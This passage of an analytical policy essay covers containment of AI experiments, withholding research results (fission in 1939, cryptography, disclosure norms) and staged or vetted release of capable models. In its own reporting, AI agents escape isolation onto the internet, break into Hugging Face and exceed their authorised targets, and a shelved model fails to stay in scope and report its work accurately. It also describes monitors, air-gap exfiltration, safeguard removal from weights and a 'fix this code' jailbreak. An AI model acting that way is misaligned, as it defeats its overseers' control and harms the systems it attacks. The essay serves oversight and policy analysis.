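A duty to report failures could also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its three cases by going through 141,000 runs, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. METR's investigators admit that worry about putting developers off future inquiries affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The new body could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to search its records and publish the number of runs as well as failures.

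For now the body is only a proposal. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a similar "technology stability board" that would evaluate models with other G7 countries. The United States, where most of the companies are, opposes binding rules that might slow innovation.

### What isolation costs and what has changed

An air gap makes a test less realistic. Real attackers look things up, download tools and use stolen passwords on live websites, and an agent without a connection cannot do any of this. A developer who sees it fail cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or only the connection, and may release a model that is more dangerous than the test suggested. Engineers can build a copy of part of the internet on the isolated network, but that takes work, and an agent that notices the copy may behave differently. Engineers also have to bring in every piece of software by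 hand and check it.

An air gap is not perfect either. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged machines at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It probably crossed the gap on a USB stick. An agent inside an air-gapped system can send something across the gap by hiding it in a file that a person later carries out.

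Isolation hinders some experiments more than others, so a single rule for all of them would be wasteful. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can exploit a known flaw in one program. This kind of test needs very little from outside, so engineers could load the programs beforehand and disconnect the machines. A test of how an agent researches a target needs some version of the web. By the logic of the biosafety levels, the first test should run behind an air gap, and so should the second unless there is a good reason to run it elsewhere.

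OpenAI has adopted some containment measures. It stopped using ExploitGym, locked away the research model and removed the shared service from the environment where it tests agents. High-risk experiments are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, although some can use a store of saved web pages. These experiments run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that if one layer fails, the other should still contain them. OpenAI is also using its own models to search for weaknesses in these barriers.

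OpenAI has also changed its monitoring. Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff of anything worrying within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the experiment. Staff did the opposite on 27 June, when they traced an alarm to the agents and let them continue. OpenAI claims that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tested the system on an incident it already understood.

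OpenAI published these plans on 26 August. On 20 September, another of its research models got past the barriers and onto the internet without permission. This time, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

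## Withholding research results

Containment keeps a dangerous organism or agent inside the laboratory, but if the researchers publish how they made it, anyone with the right equipment can make another one outside. In 1939 a few physicists tried to prevent this by withholding their results, because they thought a new discovery could lead to an atomic bomb.

### Nuclear fission in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a bomb since 1933. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike more nuclei, and the chain reaction could release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share such results only among themselves. He expected most people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Britain's leading physicists disliked secrecy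 and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the versions he was then considering.

In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", as the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

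On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, and told him to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission, barely enough for a chain reaction. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted his colleagues' majority view and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

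On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a more careful plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

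Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists and partly because his team did not expect a bomb for many years, if ever. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected the private copies to reach Germany anyway, and a news service had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the same discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that somebody had sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

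On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research. Most of the leading groups outside the dictatorships had been willing to stay silent, but a single refusal ended the scheme, and Columbia published too.

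### The American review committee

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, while the Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on how a reactor might work. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations. The government's uranium committee left decisions about publication to the scientists.

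One of the results they withheld was about graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it was very few, so ordinary graphite would work if it was pure enough. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked as well. Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and never got enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

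Others are more doubtful. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle suspected in 1941 that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials seem to have preferred heavy water partly because very pure graphite would have been expensive. Germany also spent far less than the Americans did. With the correct figure, the Germans might have had a working reactor sooner, but they would still have been a long way from a bomb.

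In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a paper on the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't noticed its connection with bombs. Louis Turner of Princeton had just agreed to delay a paper predicting where that step would lead. Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley paper, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a review committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them among his subcommittee on uranium and told the editors its decisions. The system was voluntary, but the editors cooperated, and the committee stopped publication very effectively.

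Breit's committee did better than Szilard partly because the editors could stop a paper even if its author saw no danger in it, and partly because the fall of France had changed minds. The authors eventually got their credit. After the war, the editor of the *Physical Review* listed 18 withheld letters and articles. According to APS News (2024), the list included a report on element 94, now called plutonium, that had reached the journal in January 1941.

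### What readers learned from the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and found no articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because in 1940 he and a colleague had announced that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck, and the Americans did not respond. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a later Soviet account that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

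Some invented numbers illustrate Flerov's reasoning. Suppose he had initially put the chance of a secret American project at 10%. If the articles had a 90% chance of disappearing with such a project and a 5% chance without one, their absence would raise his estimate to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%.

The Kremlin also had better evidence, because Soviet intelligence reported on the British and American work soon after the German invasion of June 1941 (Högselius and Klüppelberg, *Bomb Geographies*). Earlier publications had already done some of the damage. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) proposed military use of atomic energy and drew mostly on papers published abroad.

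Editors can make a gap in publication less revealing by withholding papers on many subjects instead of just one. The American committee covered every field of possible military interest, but specialists could still see which colleagues had stopped publishing. The censorship was also public knowledge, since TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced it and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

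Secrecy about the details of the atomic bomb became less useful once everyone knew that such a bomb could work. In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Former members of the bomb project argued that there was "no secret to be kept".

### Codes and software flaws

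In the 1970s university researchers began to publish encryption methods strong enough to worry the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1981, after talks with the agency, a study group of academics recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors could send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication and the agency could ask for changes. Authors who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee or publish anyway. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and harmful.

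Some researchers took part, and the agency seems to have objected to few of their papers. The scheme could do little about researchers abroad, for whom American secrecy made no sense. In 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a patent application for a method of proving identity. The inventors were Israelis who had already lectured on the method, and the government withdrew the order within days.

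Secrecy lasted longer when only a few people had the necessary skills. In 1974 designers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their new cipher against it but, at the NSA's request, did not say how. Academics did not publish the method until around 1990. In the meantime IBM's customers were protected, but other designers could not test their ciphers against the attack. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that cryptographers usually share their designs so that as many people as possible can look for flaws.

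In coordinated disclosure, researchers who find a software flaw tell the maker first and publish only after the maker has had time to write a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the company could keep the flaw secret forever and would have little reason to pay for a repair. Publication still carries some risk once a patch exists, because users have to install it and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

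### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication makes misuse more or less likely. It does not consider the other benefits of open science, so it covers only part of the decision to publish.

Publication does little extra harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another. The harm also depends on whether attackers can use the knowledge, and so on whether they read and understand such work and how much else they need. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range differs for each part of a release. A new idea helps expert groups, working code helps people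 with less skill, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too, for example by studying a detector in order to evade it.

A warning does little for defenders who already know about the danger or could easily have found the same solution. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to distribute. Disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders, because engineers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Disclosing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, since a blueprint for enriching uranium does not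 help anyone protect against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI exploits are often more like those in locks than those in software, because many misuses take advantage of social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People rely on recognising each other's voices, and nobody can patch that habit. Software might detect fake voices, but somebody would have to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their systems to escape detection. Large technology companies, unlike many attackers, are also likely to discover the relevant ideas without reading them in published research. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

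They were writing mainly about text and speech. Part of their argument is weaker for hostile agents, because an agent that breaks into computers exploits software, which engineers can patch. But a general method of attack will still work on the next flaw after engineers have fixed the first.

### A hypothetical paper on coordinating agents

Suppose a team finds a reliable way for a thousand agents to divide up a large task and carry on when some fail. The team developed the method for repairing old software and wants to publish a paper with working code, but the same method would help someone attack a thousand companies.

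| Factor | How it applies to the paper |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Leading laboratories could, and OpenAI's agents improvised a crude version in July 2026. Most criminal groups probably could not build a reliable one. |
| Could attackers use it? | Easily with the code. With only a general description, they would need good engineers. |
| Do defenders need the warning? | Not much, since METR has already described a large group of cooperating agents. |
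| Would more people work on defences? | Probably, because security companies could test their products against it. |
| Is there a good defence? | Perhaps. Monitors could look for signs of coordination, but legitimate groups of agents would show many of them too. |
| Could the defence spread? | AI companies could monitor their own services, but not models that attackers run on their own computers. |

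On these assumptions, the code helps attackers more than defenders, because it gives less skilled groups something they could not have made themselves. The general finding is less dangerous and largely known. The team could publish how well the method works and what defenders should look for, and share the code only with people who test defences. Even the advice to defenders carries some risk, because attackers can read it and learn what to hide.

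Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same method. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, rather than what difference one paper makes. If a rival's paper really is due next month, waiting gives the world only one more month, and the team may lose credit for the result. But if every group with the result reasons this way, they will all rush to publish.

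### The unilateralist's curse

Even groups with no wish to be first may publish dangerous results too often. Suppose *n* groups have the same dangerous result, and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe to publish. All of them withhold it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one publishes it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, that probability is 40% with 10 groups and 92% with 50.

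The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When each of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for them all. In 1939 a team that did not expect a bomb for many years published its results, and in effect made the decision for the physicists who feared one.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can discuss the evidence and decide together. If they cannot talk, each can demand stronger evidence before it acts alone. With 10 groups, each would have to reduce its chance of error to about 0.5% to bring the overall risk back down to 5%. The groups can also defer to a majority vote or to an institution authorized to decide. If at least six of the 10 groups had to judge the result safe, the chance of publication would fall to about three in a million.

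That last figure depends on the groups' errors being independent. Groups that read the same papers and have the same hopes will often make the same mistakes, and a vote among them is no better at correcting a shared mistake than a vote among copies of one agent.

The main objection is that these remedies can suppress useful work. If every group has a veto and each misjudges a safe paper 5% of the time, 10 groups will block 40% of safe papers. Higher standards of evidence also block safe papers. Suppose a group's errors follow a bell curve, and it misjudges 5% of clearly dangerous papers and 5% of equally clearly safe ones. If it raises its standard until it publishes only 0.5% of the dangerous papers, it will also withhold about 24% of the safe ones. Wrongly withholding a safe paper does little harm if nine other groups have the same result, because one of them will almost certainly publish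 it, but useful work is lost if no other group has the result.

A majority can also have bad reasons for withholding results. If most companies would rather hide a weakness they all share, the one that publishes it helps the public. A company therefore has more reason to defer to the majority when the others are judging the danger to the public than when they are protecting themselves.

### How AI laboratories came to publish less

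AI researchers took up these questions seriously in 2018, when Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that researchers in especially risky areas assess possible misuse before publishing. The debate intensified the next year, when OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2. Some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. Others, drawing on computer security, favoured publication. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news, and published its code so that people could work on defences.

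In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) attributed much of the disagreement over withholding research to different beliefs about the risks of misuse, whether withholding works, and how soon more dangerous systems would arrive. They warned that secrecy could give a few rich companies and countries control over the technology. They wanted established procedures for these decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Google had said that year that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it. In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a public record of papers that reviewers had rejected as too risky, with figures on the papers' fields and institutions.

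Commercial competition then changed publishing more than any of these proposals did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and safety, but didn't say which reason applied to which details.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before a paper could appear. One said he could not imagine the company today publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Staff also said the company had blocked a paper that made its model Gemini look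 worse than its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish long reports on how their new models perform in safety tests, but much less about how they train them. Anthropic has said it generally withholds research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. All three still publish some safety research. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger public safety, but they must describe the kind of redactions they made and why, and keep the full text for five years.

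Withholding results now has the same weaknesses it had in 1939. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, and kept the details of the method secret. But every competitor could learn from the announcement that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well on many tests and published a detailed account of its training.

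### Telling safety from commercial advantage

A company can withhold the same result for both commercial and safety reasons. A better training method, for example, can help a rival catch up and also help somebody build a dangerous model. Outsiders cannot see the company's motives, but they can look at which results it withholds and for how long.

If a company withholds papers only to prevent misuse, it should hold back dangerous details whether or not they are flattering. It has no safety reason to suppress a finding that its own model performs worse than a competitor's. Its delays should last until defenders are ready, rather than a fixed six months, which suits a company that wants a head start. It should also be willing to show the withheld work to independent experts who can keep a secret. By these tests, the rules reported at Google DeepMind look mostly commercial, although the reporting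 relied on unnamed staff.

When a company withholds results, whatever its motive, outsiders lose the means to check its claims. Shevlane and Dafoe note that people cannot hold a laboratory accountable without some openness about what it is working on. Much published work is already hard to check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined 10 papers on making AI systems safe. None cited an independent check of its main claim, and only one met his standard for transparency. He was the only rater, and with so small a sample, the true share with an independent check could be as high as about 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose papers companies may cite as evidence that a model is safe to release.

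### A ladder of disclosure

In July 2026 Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, proposed a middle course between publishing everything and leaving the decision to the laboratory. His rules are for research on AI safety and alignment, and they separate the evidence for a claim from the material that would let somebody misuse it. He compares this to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The researchers choose one of four levels:

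| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the tests and the overall results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, only to vetted people who repeat or attack the work |
| L3, delayed release | At first only the fact that something exists and why it is restricted, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

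Different parts of one project can fall under different levels. The Toronto group redacted its paper on the worm (L1) and planned to offer the code to vetted researchers (L2). The American biosecurity board had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers.

A committee must approve each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not take part in the study, and an outside expert, although a company can sometimes use its own safety team instead of the expert. The committee records who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether other measures could reduce it. It then chooses a level of restriction and sets a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A public log lists the kind of material withheld, the level, when the committee will review the decision, and who signed it. Anyone can challenge a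 restriction. A new committee then rules on the challenge, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

The signed log would make it harder to use safety as a vague excuse. The scheme is weaker on commercial secrets, because Navaie lets researchers use the same ladder to protect them but the committee's questions are all about misuse. A company that only wants to keep a method from its rivals can either answer those questions dishonestly or restrict the material without a real test. A separate entry for commercial reasons, with its own time limit, would fix this.

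The log also has the problem that Flerov illustrated, because an entry can reveal that there is something to find. Navaie thinks a laboratory can announce that a restriction exists, and its basic rationale, without defeating the restriction. That is probably true of a list of attack prompts, since everyone knows such prompts exist. It is less likely to be true of a surprising discovery. Competitors and attackers would learn what to look for from an entry saying that a laboratory had withheld a new method for coordinating agents. The committee could describe the material more vaguely, or tell only a regulator at first, but outsiders would then find it harder to challenge the decision.

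Navaie calls the rules a proposal, not a proven remedy. When he and a second rater applied his wider code to three papers, they agreed on 83% of their scores. This shows that people can use the scoring system, but not that it prevents harm. He also expects laboratories to be reluctant to adopt the code alone, because it would burden them and not their competitors. Conferences could require it for papers that make important safety claims, and funders could pay for independent checks. A company that needs neither the conference nor the money could still ignore both, so he also wants regulators and government buyers to ask for this kind of evidence.

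## Releasing AI models in stages or to vetted users

A company that keeps its training methods secret must still decide who may use the finished model. In a staged release, the company publishes the model in steps and looks for misuse between them. With structured access, the company keeps the model unpublished and lets people use it only through a service the company controls or after vetting them.

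### Holding the weights or using a service

Downloading a capable model helps an attacker more than reading a paper about an attack agent, because the model is already most of such an agent. Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run as many copies as their computers allow. In 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models. The larger one runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Anyone who rents 1,000 such processors can run at least 1,000 copies without asking OpenAI.

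Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and usually add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. A person with the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Many casual users will not bother, so the safeguards in a published model still deter some misuse, but they do little against a skilled attacker.

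A company that hosts its model processes every request itself, so it can keep records, close the account of someone who is attacking a hospital, and withdraw the model from everyone if it discovers a new danger. Some users evade these controls by hiding who they are or finding a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. Others train their own model on the hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. The company can still tighten a hosted service after release, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

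### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued any text a user gave it, often convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions.

| Size (number of weights) | Date of publication |
|---|---|
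| 124 million | 14 February 2019 |
| 355 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 |

The staged release of GPT-2 took 264 days. OpenAI used the time to watch online forums for signs of misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, though watching forums is more likely to catch amateurs who boast about what they do than a government secretly running a propaganda operation. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible the generated text was, the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the final release seemed to add little danger from more believable text. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause.

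Other people could train a similar model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, because he came to think that a habit of caution mattered more than this particular model. On 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For the remaining 75 days that OpenAI withheld its model, anyone could get a similar one because a single team had decided to publish, as in the unilateralist's curse.

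Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had briefed journalists before the announcement, and newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, complained that OpenAI was spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI's defenders replied that researchers should practise caution on a fairly harmless model before anyone built a dangerous one.

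Both sides were partly right. OpenAI got far more attention than a routine release would have brought, but it also paid for research into misuse and eventually published everything. Little harm followed the full release, so the danger from GPT-2 itself was probably small. When OpenAI finished the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access through a service.

### Claude Mythos Preview

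Anthropic went further in April 2026 and offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. It judged the model too good at finding software flaws for a general release. About 50 organisations had access at first, and about 150 in 15 countries had it later, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*.

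Test results supported the decision. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it was also the first to carry out a simulated network break-in from start to finish. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders need a head start for this kind of work, though Mozilla's success does not show that the other partners used their early access equally well.

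Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that Mythos continued a trend. In 2024 an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in a common database program, and by the summer of 2025 one of Google's agents had found about 20 flaws in widely used software. If he is right, competitors would soon reach the same level, and Anthropic's restriction could delay wider access to these abilities only for a limited time.

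### The export directive of June 2026

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to selected users. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

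The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. The order was apparently based on an unpublished paper by researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the paper, described the experiment in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers asked the models to review code for security issues, using some code with known flaws and some in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused, they got around the refusal by asking it to "fix this code".

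Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

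Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while their adversaries, including users of Chinese models, were advancing quickly.

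Most public information about the experiment comes from Anthropic and the expert it consulted, so outsiders cannot check it against the paper. Moussouris wrote that asking a model to repair code does not bypass its safeguards, but told a reporter that the paper's method did. Legitimate repair requests are hard to distinguish from attempts to bypass safeguards because a programmer protecting a website and a criminal trying to break into it can make the same request. Both can learn from the repair where the flaw is. A filter that checks only the request cannot tell them apart, but vetting sometimes can because it also considers who is asking.

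The way the government restored access fits this reasoning. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), while Fable 5 stayed unavailable despite its stronger safeguards. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make it harder to abuse Fable's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

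### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

OpenAI limited what most users could do with GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September 2026. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during testing, which OpenAI reported to the software's makers.

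OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying customers over the following days. OpenAI built it to refuse advanced security tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. For example, it will not write a working exploit. OpenAI planned to relax such limits for vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Ordinary customers can still use the model to write software or fill in a tax form. This arrangement preserves most of the model's commercial value and, as long as jailbreaks remain rare, withholds the abilities most useful to attackers.

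Vetting users does not help much if the model acts beyond what they have authorised. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. An honest customer using such a model could unintentionally start an unauthorised attack.

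Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. The trouble with GPT-6.1 suggests that a developer cannot assume the next version will behave as well as the last.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, the model is also at the Critical level, and OpenAI restricts some high-risk requests and has strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions. As with GPT-6.1, OpenAI decided for itself whether the model was good enough.

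### How much time withholding buys

A restriction loses much of its value once people can download a similar model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones overall. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview, a comparable open model would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

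These figures measure the time between two releases, but attackers may have to wait more or less time than that. Some do not need an open model, because they can steal a closed model's weights or get round a hosted model's safeguards. Others cannot use an open model when it appears. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. An attacker also has to choose targets and avoid detection, and a test of hacking skill may not cover those abilities.

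The damage depends on what defenders do while a model's release is delayed. An attack may never happen if they use a five-month delay to fix the flaw it would exploit, but the delay only postpones the attack if they do nothing.

Price also determines how many agents an attacker can afford to run. The institute estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, at advertised prices. At those rates, $1,000 would pay for about 12 runs with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. The comparison uses equal amounts of text and doesn't account for how often each model succeeds, but a cheap model can be worth using even if it fails often.

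### Whom a restriction delays

Commey uses a mathematical model to study who has to wait when a company restricts a dual-use AI model. He considers skilled attackers, casual attackers and defenders. Skilled attackers and defenders both look for substitutes, such as a stolen copy or a foreign model. He assumes each of these two groups finds one at a constant rate, λ per year, so the chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*).

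In his main example, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, a skilled attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights immediately would have given both the model, raising the attacker's chance by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. The restriction therefore holds defenders back more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop.

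Publication could still be a mistake. Casual attackers would rarely find a substitute for the model, so they gain almost the full use of it, and nobody can recall it once it is published. Commey weighs these drawbacks, along with the harm that skilled attackers do when they are ahead of defenders, against benefits such as privacy and competition, and compares four policies. Higher scores in the table are better.

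| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of 2,048 cases in which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

For the last column, Commey varied 13 of his assumptions, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and how much harm casual attackers do. He chose the ranges himself, so the percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 32.3% of the cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. He also assumed that more open policies bring larger everyday benefits. He varied the size of that advantage but never reversed it, so a reader who doubts it has reason to give less weight to the success of open weights.

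A head start protects people only if defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With the values in the main example, a one-year head start has about a 70% chance of success. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the chance falls to 11%. A company that offers early access should therefore check whether its partners are using the model to make repairs.

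### A head start for defenders

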